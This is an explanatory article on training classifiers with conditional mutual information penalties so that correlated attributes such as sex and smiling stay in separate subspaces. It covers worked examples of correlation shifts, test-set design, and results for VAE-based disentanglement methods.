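# Correlation Shifts and Conditional Mutual Information: Training Classifiers That Keep Correlated Attributes Apart

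## Attributes, correlation shifts and disentangled representations

Disentangled representation learning tries to describe each input, such as a photograph, by several separate blocks of numbers, one for each property of interest. A classifier of this kind should recognise a smile without relying on whose face it is. In most real data, however, some combinations of properties are far more common than others, and their proportions can change once the classifier is in use. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proposed a training method for this situation based on conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory.

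An attribute is a labelled property of an example. In one experiment, Funke and colleagues used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits labelled with many attributes. They took two attributes they already considered causally unrelated, "male" and "smiling", and selected photographs so that the correlation between them rose as high as 0.8. At 0.8, most men in the selection smile and most women do not.

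Suppose, for simple arithmetic, that half of the faces are male and half are smiling. The correlation is then the share of faces on which the two labels agree (a smiling man, or a woman who is not smiling) minus the share on which they disagree. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means agreement on 90% of the faces. Out of 100 photographs:

| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
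| Man, smiling | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| Man, not smiling | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Woman, smiling | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Woman, not smiling | 45 | 25 | 5 |

Every column contains 50 men and 50 smiles, and a smile looks the same in all of them, but the columns differ in how often men and smiles occur together. In a correlation shift, attribute values occur together more or less often in use than they did in training, while each attribute looks the same. If the correlation in training is 0.8, smiling men and unsmiling women are common, while unsmiling men and smiling women are rare.

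While the correlation between sex and smiling holds, a classifier has a good statistical reason to use it. Suppose a man's mouth is partly in shadow, and what is visible is three times as likely on an unsmiling face as on a smiling one. Nine in ten men in the training data smile, so the odds of a smile start at 9 to 1 and fall to 3 to 1 once the mouth is taken into account. The best guess is still "smiling", with 75% confidence, even though the mouth alone suggests otherwise. At correlation 0, the probability of a smile would be only 25%. In a sharp, well-lit picture, the mouth would settle the question and his sex would add almost nothing, so a classifier gains more from using the correlation when the data are noisier.

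Correlations can arise because one attribute affects the other, or because something unobserved affects both. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height, which both depend on age and sex. Because long feet and tall bodies nearly always come together, a model that aims only to match its training data would store a single number for "size". They argue that such a model would be less robust on people of another age or sex, and that it could not represent a change in one property with the other held fixed. They also point to fairness, since a decision about a person may have to disregard a protected characteristic that correlates with a relevant one. Not every correlation is a problem, though, and Funke and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on knowing beforehand which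 ones a model should not use.

### Encoder, subspaces and readout

The model has two stages. An encoder, f, turns the input x into a representation z, which is a list of numbers. The designer divides that list into latent subspaces z1, z2 and so on, one for each attribute s1, s2 and so on. A readout, R1, then predicts the first attribute from z1 alone, R2 predicts the second from z2 alone, and so on:

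z = f(x) = (z1, z2, …, zK), with prediction ŝk = Rk zk for each attribute k.

In the face experiment, the encoder was a small neural network that reduced an image of 64 by 64 pixels to ten numbers. Let z1 be the block of these numbers for "male" and z2 the block for "smiling". Each readout is linear, meaning it only forms weighted sums of the numbers in its block, so the encoder has to do the difficult part of recognizing the attributes.

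This division alone does not keep the attributes apart. The smiling readout has no access to z1, but the encoder receives the whole photograph, and ordinary training does not stop it from encoding some information about beard or hairstyle in z2 if that helps predict a smile.

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, describe the aim of supervised disentanglement, where every attribute has labels, as a representation of each attribute that changes only when that attribute changes. Changing whether a man is smiling should change only z2, and replacing him with a woman who has the same expression should change only z1. z2 can still help predict sex, because at correlation 0.8, guessing "male" for a face known to be smiling is right nine times in ten. A representation is therefore disentangled if each subspace carries its own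 attribute and no more information about the others than that attribute implies.

### Mutual information and conditional mutual information

To turn "nothing more" into something a computer can minimise, one needs a measure of shared information. The usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes v:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log2 [P(v) / Q(v)].

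The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. In *CS5275 Lecture 8*, university notes on information theory, Scarlett (2025) proves that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q generally changes the result. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin.

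Mutual information, or MI, is the divergence between the distribution that two variables actually have together and the one they would have if each kept its own frequencies but they were independent:

I(X; Y) = D( p(x, y) ‖ p(x) p(y) ).

It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For the faces at correlation 0.8, the actual probabilities of the four combinations are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Independence would make each of them 0.25. So

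I(male; smiling) = 0.9 · log2(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 · log2(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The same figure can be calculated from the reduction in uncertainty. The second label is binary and balanced, so it has one bit of uncertainty. Once the first label is known, the remaining uncertainty is that of an event with probability 0.1, about 0.47 bits, which is a reduction of 0.53 bits. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* opens with an equivalent case, a faulty disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten.

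Labels that agree on 90% of faces therefore share only about half of the maximum possible MI. MI is also far from proportional to correlation. At a correlation of 0.4, where the labels agree on 70% of faces, they share about 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the 0.53 bits they share at 0.8. MI doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation, so it is also 0.53 bits at −0.8, where each label still predicts the other equally well because they usually disagree.

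Conditional mutual information, or CMI, measures what two variables still have to tell about each other once a third is known. The recipe is to sort the examples by the value of the third variable, compute the MI within each group, and average over the groups in proportion to their size:

I(X; Y | Z) = average over z of D( p(x, y | z) ‖ p(x | z) p(y | z) ).

Sorting cases by a third variable can remove the dependence between two others when the third is their common cause. Funke and colleagues mention the link between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. National wealth largely explains this link, so each is a weaker predictor of the other among equally rich countries.

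We can make this exact with the faces. Suppose half of the photographs come from an agency where just under 95% of the people are men and just under 95% of the people smile, with men and women equally likely to smile. The other half come from a second agency, where just over 5% are men and just over 5% smile, again independently. Pooling the photographs gives the 45, 5, 5 and 45 of the table, so the MI between the labels is 0.53 bits. The CMI given the agency is zero, because the labels are independent within each agency.

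Conditioning can also create a dependence where none existed, so the choice of what to condition on matters. In the faces at correlation 0, sex carries no information about smiling. Sorting these faces by whether the two labels agree puts smiling men and unsmiling women in the group where they agree, and unsmiling men and smiling women in the other. Within each group, either label determines the other, so the CMI is one bit although the MI is zero.

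Funke and colleagues condition on the attributes themselves. They reason that some common cause links "male" to "smiling". In a well-separated representation, "male" determines z1 and "smiling" determines z2, so any dependence between z1 and z2 has to pass through both attributes. Conditioning on either attribute should therefore remove the dependence, even if the common cause is unknown. Among smiling faces only, for example, z1 should carry no information about z2.

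### Three training objectives

Training adjusts the encoder and the readouts to make some total as small as possible, and the methods that Funke and colleagues compare differ only in what goes into that total. Write L(ŝk, sk) for the prediction loss, a number that grows as the prediction for attribute k departs from its label. With two attributes, the supervised baseline, "Base" in their paper, consists of prediction losses alone:

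L(ŝ1, s1) + L(ŝ2, s2).

The MI penalty, "Base+MI", adds the mutual information between the subspaces:

L(ŝ1, s1) + L(ŝ2, s2) + I(z1; z2).

Unconditional independence requires that, over the whole training set, the block of the representation for "male" carry no information about the block for "smiling". This requirement conflicts with accurate prediction when the attributes are correlated.

The CMI penalty, "Base+CMI", replaces that term with two conditional ones:

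L(ŝ1, s1) + L(ŝ2, s2) + I(z1; z2 | s1) + I(z1; z2 | s2).

The CMI penalty compares z1 and z2 within groups. They should be independent among the men, among the women, among the smiling faces and among the unsmiling ones. The dependence that arises because men smile more often than women across the whole set is not penalized. But if z2 contains traces of a beard, those traces still depend on z1 among people who are all smiling, so the last term penalizes them. With more than two attributes, the MI penalty measures the dependence among all the subspaces together, while the CMI penalty has one term for each attribute k, which measures the dependence between zk and all the other subspaces given sk.

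The MI term needs no labels, but each conditional term needs the label it conditions on. Neither quantity can be calculated directly for images, so in practice a second network, the discriminator, replaces the calculation by learning to distinguish real pairs of subspaces from shuffled ones.

### Where the proposal came from

Methods for separating data into independent parts predate deep learning. Independent component analysis, which took shape in the early 1990s, tries to recover source signals from mixtures of them, as when several microphones each record several people talking at once. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent. A later generalisation, independent subspace analysis, lets each source occupy a block of several dimensions, which may depend on one another within the block but not across blocks. Funke and colleagues describe their method as a nonlinear relative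 of independent subspace analysis, with conditional independence in place of independence.

Research on disentanglement inherited the assumption that the underlying factors are independent, so that their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, p(c1, …, cn) = p(c1) · … · p(cn). The standard test sets, such as dSprites and Shapes3D, were built to satisfy this assumption. They contain synthetic images in which properties such as shape, size and position vary independently, so they can hardly show whether a method that enforces independence fails when attributes are correlated.

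Träuble and colleagues examined what happens without that protection. In a study of 4,260 models, they introduced correlations between pairs of factors and found that the usual label-free methods tended to mix the correlated factors in the representation. In one strongly correlated dataset, two of the model's dimensions each encoded a blend of an object's size and the viewing angle. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a model that assumes independent dimensions can match correlated data perfectly only if it is entangled. As remedies, they tried using a small number of labels after training, and weak supervision (pairs of images that share some factors) during training.

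Funke, Vicol and colleagues argued that the problem persists even when every attribute of every example is labelled, and that the constraint itself has to change. They released the paper as a preprint in December 2021. The conference version, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2022), appeared under the same title in August 2022 at the first Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents.

The older assumption that attributes are independent persists. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) acknowledges that its main experiments use only independent factors, unlike real cases. It tests correlated factors in an appendix, where the scores drop slightly or not at all over three training runs. Hu and Chen likewise write that methods in the field generally assume independent attributes. They credit the 2022 paper with proving that conditional independence suffices under correlation,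 though only for linear regression, and note that the method needs labels for whatever it conditions on.

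## Testing whether a classifier relies on a correlation

Accuracy on data that resemble the training data can't show whether a classifier relies on the correlation between sex and smiling, because the correlation improves guesses about unclear pictures for as long as it holds. The classifier that relies on it most can even be the most accurate on such data. A test has to change the correlation and measure how the errors change.

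### The best guess from a noisy input

Funke and colleagues tested their objectives on a toy problem in which each attribute is either +1 or −1 and the classifier receives the attributes with random noise added. A simpler version, with noise on only one attribute, can be solved with Bayes' rule alone. The numbers that follow were calculated for this report.

Take two attributes, s1 and s2, each equally often +1 and −1, with correlation c, so that they agree with probability (1+c)/2. The classifier has to predict s1. It sees s2 exactly, but in place of s1 it receives

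x1 = s1 + n,

where n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance v. In the earlier photograph of a man with his mouth in shadow, s1 corresponds to the smile and s2 to his sex.

The log-odds of s1 are the logarithm of the probability that s1 = +1 divided by the probability that s1 = −1. Given both inputs, they are a sum of two terms:

log-odds = 2x1/v + s2 · ln[(1+c)/(1−c)].

The first term, 2x1/v, is the evidence from the noisy reading. It is the difference between the exponents of two normal curves, −(x1 − 1)²/2v for the curve centred on +1 and −(x1 + 1)²/2v for the curve centred on −1. The second term is the evidence from the correlation. At c = 0.8 its size is ln 9, or about 2.2, and it has the same sign as s2. This corresponds to the starting odds of 9 to 1 for that photograph. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the same quantity, log(λ/(1−λ)), as the best output under the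 usual classification loss for a model that sees only the correlated feature, where λ is the share of examples on which feature and label agree.

Now let v = 1 and s2 = +1. The best classifier predicts +1 whenever 2x1 + 2.2 is positive, which means whenever x1 is above about −1.1. Without s2 the dividing line would be at 0. The correlation has moved it beyond −1, which is the average reading for examples whose true value is −1, so slightly more than half of those examples fall on the wrong side. The classifier errs on 54% of them. An example with s1 = +1, by contrast, needs noise below −2.1 to be misread, and that happens 1.8% of the time. The case s2 = −1 is the mirror image. Common combinations thus have an error of 1.8% and rare ones 54%, and the overall error depends on the mixture:

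| Correlation in the test data | Share of common combinations | Error when using s2 | Error when ignoring s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 90% | 7% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 28% | 16% |
| −0.8 | 10% | 49% | 16% |

No classifier with these inputs can have an error rate below 7% on the training distribution. One that ignores s2 is robust because its error rate is 16% whatever the correlation, but that is nine percentage points worse for as long as the training correlation holds. Anyone who compares it with the classifier that uses s2 on a validation set with the training correlation will pick the one that uses s2. That would still be the right choice if the correlation weakened only moderately, because the two classifiers have equal error rates at a correlation of about 0.46.

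The size of the failure is realistic. In the face experiment, the supervised baseline of Funke and colleagues misclassified about half of the unsmiling men, although the close match with 54% is partly due to the convenient choice of v = 1.

### Why the failure needs both noise and correlation

The classifier in this example is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true odds and has learned them. For such a classifier, reliance on s2 does damage only when noise and correlation occur together. If c = 0, the second term is ln 1 = 0 and s2 drops out. If v is close to 0, the first term is so large for nearly every reading that adding or subtracting 2.2 changes no decisions. Between these extremes the effect grows quickly:

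| Noise variance v | Training correlation | Error on common combinations | Error on rare combinations | Rise in overall error when the correlation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 3 points |
| 1 | 0.4 | 8% | 28% | 4 points |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8% | 54% | 21 points |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3% | 96% | 38 points |

Halving the correlation at v = 1 cuts the damage to about a fifth. More noise always increases the damage here, but only because s2 stays noiseless however noisy s1 becomes. In the regression experiments of Funke and colleagues, both attributes were noisy, and the baseline lost the most at strong correlations and intermediate noise. Very heavy noise makes the second attribute as unreadable as the first, which leaves little to exploit.

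A classifier may do well on sharp pictures of rare combinations and fail on blurred ones, so the test data should be about as noisy as the data the classifier will be used on. Funke and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, which are so clean that the baseline already did well, and they had to cover parts of the digits to make the effect visible.

### What deep networks add

Deep networks do not always learn the true odds, and they can rely on a correlation that the best guess would not use. Research usually distinguishes core features, which are relevant to the label itself, from spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies what it calls one of the most canonical cases, in which the core features determine the training labels perfectly and the spurious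 features do so only imperfectly. This is the case v = 0, where a well-specified classifier would not need s2.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses why small networks fail in such a case. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends, without errors, on whether the first two entries differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), and the third entry agrees with the label in most examples. Neither of the first two entries is informative alone, so the network has to learn to combine them, but it can use the third immediately. In a simulated run with 100 entries and 90% agreement, again a correlation of 0.8, the network's weight on the third entry grew exponentially early in training and then hindered learning of the true rule.

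They also proved that if the share of rare examples shrinks fast enough as the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on common examples and 0% on rare ones, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. With a larger share of rare examples, their simulated networks did eventually learn the rule, though some neurons kept the shortcut. The proof covers two-layer networks on one artificial problem, so it shows a mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it operates in practice.

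Other analyses support this. According to *Complexity Matters*, once a network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the core feature at 4λ(1−λ) times the normal speed, which is 36% of normal at 90% agreement. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that networks fit the spurious feature first when it is both frequent and stronger than the core feature. Noise can also affect what the encoder learns. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that, roughly speaking, ordinary training is guaranteed to produce usable core features only when they are less noisy than the spurious ones. The worked example does not meet this condition, because s1 is noisy and s2 is clear.

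More data of the same kind can stop a classifier relying on a simple but unreliable clue, but it can also lead the classifier to rely on a more complex clue that predicts the label better in training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They treated learning as compression, so that a complicated rule is worth using only if it predicts enough additional labels to make up for its complexity. In one setting, the digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks with few training examples used the colour, and networks with more examples used the shape. In another setting, a set of watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did but took more examples to learn. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the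 watermarks when they had more. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the observed ones. The switch to watermarks is the same failure as in the worked example, because the network moves towards the best guess under the training distribution, and that guess depends on a correlation.

Large pretrained models can also rely on misleading correlations. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 kinds of misleading cue. For instance, an open umbrella can lead a model to answer "rainy" even though the sun is shining. On synthetic images containing such cues, OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would give 40.7%. Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy on the cue images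 from 42.9% to 58.1%, still far below its accuracy on ordinary questions.

These figures overstate how often the models fail in general, because Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept only cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The benchmark does show that such failures occur, including in models other than GPT-4o. All 15 models are more than a year old.

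More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect in at least some systems. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) examined a linear classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars using DINOv3, a pretrained image model, and found that it relied partly on a view down a receding railway track. Correcting this raised the average accuracy over the combinations of car type and track from 96.4% to 97.2%, so the shortcut's known effect on accuracy was under one point. In language, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that the pretrained model DeBERTa-v3 did much better than the older BERT on the worst-handled group of a standard sentence-pair dataset. Better pretraining seems to reduce reliance on correlations, but one still has to measure how much remains in a particular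 classifier.

### Building the test sets

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, give the formal basis for such a measurement. They write the distribution of labelled images as a product:

p(x, s1, s2) = p(s1, s2) · p(x | s1, s2).

A correlation shift changes only the first factor, the frequencies of the attribute combinations, so a tester can create the shift by choosing how many examples of each combination to keep.

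For balanced attributes, a correlation of c requires a share of (1+c)/4 for each of the two combinations in which the attributes agree and (1−c)/4 for each of the other two. To keep as many images as possible, divide the number available for each combination by its required share. The smallest of the four results is the largest possible total. Suppose a held-out collection contains 2,000 smiling men, 3,000 unsmiling women, 2,500 smiling women and 1,200 unsmiling men. At a correlation of 0.8 the smiling men set the limit, since 2,000/0.45 ≈ 4,444. At 0 and −0.8 the unsmiling men do. Rounded down so that every share comes out exactly, the sets are:

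| | Matched (0.8) | Uncorrelated (0) | Anticorrelated (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, smiling | 1,998 | 1,200 | 133 |
| Woman, not smiling | 1,998 | 1,200 | 133 |
| Woman, smiling | 222 | 1,200 | 1,197 |
| Man, not smiling | 222 | 1,200 | 1,197 |
| Total | 4,440 | 4,800 | 2,660 |

Funke and colleagues followed this approach with the face data, keeping as many images in each set as they could while matching the chosen correlation exactly. They also subsampled the training data to compare methods at several training correlations. Someone checking an existing classifier needs only the test sets.

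The anticorrelated set gives the clearest signal because it consists mostly of rare combinations. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, also reverses the correlation from training to test. It notes that people use context too and that doing so is not always harmful, so a large drop in accuracy is concerning only if the correlation could plausibly change in use.

All three sets should contain the same proportion of men and the same proportion of smiles. Otherwise the result reflects both a correlation shift and a change in how common each attribute is, which Wiles and colleagues treat as a separate kind of shift. For unbalanced attributes with frequencies p and q, a correlation of c requires the share of examples with both to be pq + c·√[p(1−p)q(1−q)]. The other three shares then follow from p and q.

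### Reading the errors

The most informative result is the error for each combination separately. If common combinations have error a and rare ones error b, then the error on balanced data with correlation c is

a(1+c)/2 + b(1−c)/2.

With a = 1.8% and b = 54%, this formula gives the three overall errors of the worked example. It also lets a tester use every image. The tester can estimate the error for unsmiling men from all 1,200 of them, even though the matched set can include only 222, and then calculate the overall error at any correlation. If the anticorrelated data come from a new source, the error for each combination should still match the old one, apart from chance variation. A clear difference means that the images themselves have changed, for instance because they were taken with a different camera.

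Images with rare combinations may be harder to classify, so a high error on them does not by itself prove that the classifier relies on the correlation. A good control is to train the same kind of classifier on uncorrelated data of the same size, as Funke and colleagues did to obtain a reference level. If unsmiling men are still the worst group, the correlation does not fully explain their high error.

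A more direct control is to change only one feature of the input. Marty and colleagues shuffled a single feature, such as colour, across the test examples and measured the loss of accuracy. In the worked example, shuffling s2 would raise the error from 7% to 28%. Sex is harder to shuffle across photographs, but generative models now make something similar possible. Bender and colleagues edited images along one direction of a pretrained model's representation, then checked both that the intended feature had changed and that the classifier's decision had flipped.

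Small groups make all of these comparisons uncertain. A matched test set of 1,000 faces at correlation 0.8 contains only 50 unsmiling men. If the classifier gets 27 of them wrong, the observed error is 54%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 40% to 67%. An anticorrelated set of the same size contains 450 unsmiling men, and the same error rate would give an interval of about 49% to 59%. Measuring an error near 50% to within five points takes roughly 380 examples of the combination.

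Many standard datasets have a smaller share of rare examples than that. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports that rare examples make up 5% of the original training data in Waterbirds, which shows birds on land and water backgrounds, and 0.5% in BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age and gender are correlated. A test set of 1,000 examples with BFFHQ's proportion would have five rare ones.

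Studies in this field often summarise errors with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, uses it as the main measure alongside average accuracy. When groups are small, the estimate tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low partly by chance.

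Accuracy on a rare combination of attributes also varies more from one training run to the next than average accuracy does, and a confidence interval for a single trained classifier does not capture this variation. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a Waterbirds comparison in which one method had an average accuracy of 92.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over five runs, and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A two-point difference between classifiers on a rare combination may therefore be due only to the random starting point of training.

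## Why forcing subspaces to be independent loses information

When attributes are correlated, two subspaces cannot be independent of each other and also describe their own attributes completely. This limits an obvious remedy for a classifier that fails the test for a correlation shift, which is to retrain it so that its subspaces share no information. Methods for doing this existed well before the 2022 paper, and most were designed for data without labels.

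### Total correlation and shuffled codes

The label-free methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from the code. The encoder adds randomness, so each image x has a distribution of possible codes, q(z | x). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which keeps these distributions close to a fixed distribution p(z) with independent dimensions. The β-VAE, an early method for disentanglement, multiplies this divergence by a weight β greater than 1.

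Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the divergence, averaged over the dataset, is a sum of three parts:

average of D( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ D( q(zj) ‖ p(zj) ).

The first part is the information that the code carries about the image. A larger β penalises this information too, so the reconstructions get worse. The last part keeps each dimension close to its fixed distribution. The middle part is the total correlation, which measures the dependence among all d dimensions of the code:

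TC(z) = D( q(z1, …, zd) ‖ q(z1) · … · q(zd) ).

With two dimensions, the total correlation is the mutual information between them. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE puts extra weight on this term alone. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) independently proposed an equivalent objective, called FactorVAE.

The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly during training. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each dimension separately, so the first number in a code may come from one image and the second from another. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each dimension but removes the dependence between dimensions. A discriminator then learns to estimate the probability D(z) that a code z is real rather than shuffled. For the best possible discriminator, D(z)/(1 − D(z)) is the code's probability among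 real codes divided by its probability among shuffled ones. The average logarithm of this ratio over the real codes is the total correlation.

Suppose the code for a face consists of just the two labels, "male" and "smiling", at correlation 0.8. Smiling men make up 45% of the real codes and 25% of the shuffled ones, a ratio of 1.8, so the best discriminator gives such a code a probability of 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, of being real. For unsmiling men, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The two labels agree in 90% of real codes and disagree in 10%, so averaging the base-2 logarithms of the ratios with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the MI between the labels, 0.53 bits. Because this MI is above zero, the penalty pushes the encoder to change the codes even though they are exactly right.

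β-TCVAE needs no discriminator. It estimates how common a code is in the whole dataset from the other images in the same batch. The estimate is biased, but there is no second network to tune.

The MI penalty that Funke and colleagues tested applies the same idea to a supervised model but shuffles whole subspaces instead of single numbers. At each training step, the algorithm pairs z1 from one image with z2 from another. The discriminator learns to distinguish these pairs from the real ones, while the encoder learns to make them harder to tell apart.

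Many earlier methods shuffle subspaces in this way. MI penalties are also common in domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier trained on one source of data work on another. One subspace may hold the class, such as a diagnosis, and another the domain, such as the hospital that took the scan. Class and domain are correlated whenever one hospital sees more cases of a disease than the other.

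Kim and Mnih noted that total correlation is also zero if the codes ignore the image, so a low value means little unless the reconstructions are good. They acknowledged that their definition of disentanglement does not allow for correlated factors, and considered it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic datasets.

### Unsupervised models mix correlated factors

The first evidence on correlated data was encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained models on synthetic faces that differed only in pose, and varied how often the poses occurred together. Sampling bias lowered the overall chance of a disentangled model, but β-TCVAE still did better than β-VAE. However, the bias was mild, with the most frequent pose only four times as likely as the least frequent, whereas smiling men are nine times as common as unsmiling men at correlation 0.8.

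Träuble and colleagues tested much stronger correlations. They trained 4,260 models, 2,880 without supervision and 1,380 with weak supervision. The unsupervised models covered six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, each with six settings and five random starting points, for a total of 180 models per combination of dataset and correlation strength.

To create a correlation, they drew training images so that two factors c1 and c2, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, tended to have similar values:

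p(c1, c2) ∝ exp( −(c1 − c2)² / 2σ² ).

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The experiments used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, as well as uncorrelated data. For factors with many evenly spaced values, these give ordinary correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. At σ = 0.2, an image that combines the highest value of one factor with the lowest of the other is almost 300,000 times rarer than one where the two match.

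They measured entanglement by training decision trees to predict each factor from the code, which gives a weight for how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. They then drew a link between a factor and a dimension wherever the weight exceeded a threshold. Two factors that depend on the same dimension are connected in this network of links. The entanglement score of a pair is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected, so a high score means that they share an important dimension. The averages over 180 models were:

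| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D, where two other pairs, both involving object colour, also scored 0.23 to 0.29, compared with about 0.1 or less for the rest. Scores on the other two datasets also rise, but only slightly. Standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend, which Träuble and colleagues attribute partly to averaging over many factors, most of which were uncorrelated.

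Training can push a VAE to mix correlated factors, because its decoder assumes independent dimensions. If one dimension represented sex and another smiling, the model would assign equal probability to all four combinations, although two of them make up 90% of the data. The model can fit the data better with dimensions that are independent in the data but correspond to neither attribute.

With numerical factors, such dimensions are easy to find. Take foot length and body height, both rescaled to have the same variance. Their sum and their difference are uncorrelated whatever the correlation between the two measurements, because

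Cov(s1 + s2, s1 − s2) = Var(s1) − Var(s2) = 0.

If the measurements are jointly normal, the sum and difference are independent. They also keep all the information in the original measurements, since adding them and halving the result gives s1. The blends of size and angle that Träuble and colleagues found in Shapes3D had much the same form: one dimension changed size and angle together, and another changed them in opposite directions. One such model could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had practically no chance of appearing in its training data, so it had mixed the factors without losing the information about them.

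This also explains why a few labels were enough to repair the representation. Träuble and colleagues picked out the two dimensions that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from them to the true values, and replaced the two dimensions with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. More labels helped little or not at all.

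The repair does not always work so well. Linear regression fails if the two factors are spread over more than two dimensions, or if one of them has no natural order, as with colour. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and object size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. Its labelled images were also sampled so that the factors were independent, so someone with only correlated data would first need to find or make such images.

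The weakly supervised models, which were trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even when the pairs never broke the correlation. These pairs evidently give a model information that the independence assumption does not.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because later work has tested harder cases. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, trained more than 20,000 models, with up to three correlated pairs at once or with one factor correlated with all the others. They scored each model on uncorrelated images, where 100 means that every dimension is useful for predicting only one factor. The median scores on Shapes3D were:

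| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 71 | 72 | 56 | 37 | 38 |
| β-TCVAE | 77 | 71 | 64 | 47 | 50 |
| FactorVAE | 66 | 71 | 57 | 47 | 32 |

Correlating a single pair of factors hardly changes the score, as expected, because the score is an average over all the factors. With three correlated pairs, every method does clearly worse. Roth and colleagues also found that a larger β, which enforces independence more strongly, made disentanglement worse on correlated data. Their method requires only that every combination of values be possible, however rare.

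Dropping the independence penalty may also help. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* uses no such penalty, and its score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three correlated pairs. β-TCVAE fell from 77 to 47, but the training set-ups differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, also criticise VAE methods for assuming independence when the process that generates the data has none. They aim to separate what is common to all patients or species from what is specific to some.

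### Supervised models discard information

A supervised model with one subspace per attribute cannot use the trick with sums and differences. The readout for smiling receives only z2, so if z2 mixed smiling and sex, the readout could not separate them without z1. The prediction losses therefore make each subspace encode its own attribute. If the subspaces must also be independent, at least one of them has to lose information about its attribute.

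Funke and colleagues state this as Proposition 3.1. It uses the entropy H(s), the uncertainty about an attribute before one has seen anything. A subspace determines its attribute completely if I(zk; sk) = H(sk). The proposition is:

If I(s1; s2) > 0 and I(z1; z2) = 0, then I(zk; sk) < H(sk) for at least one k.

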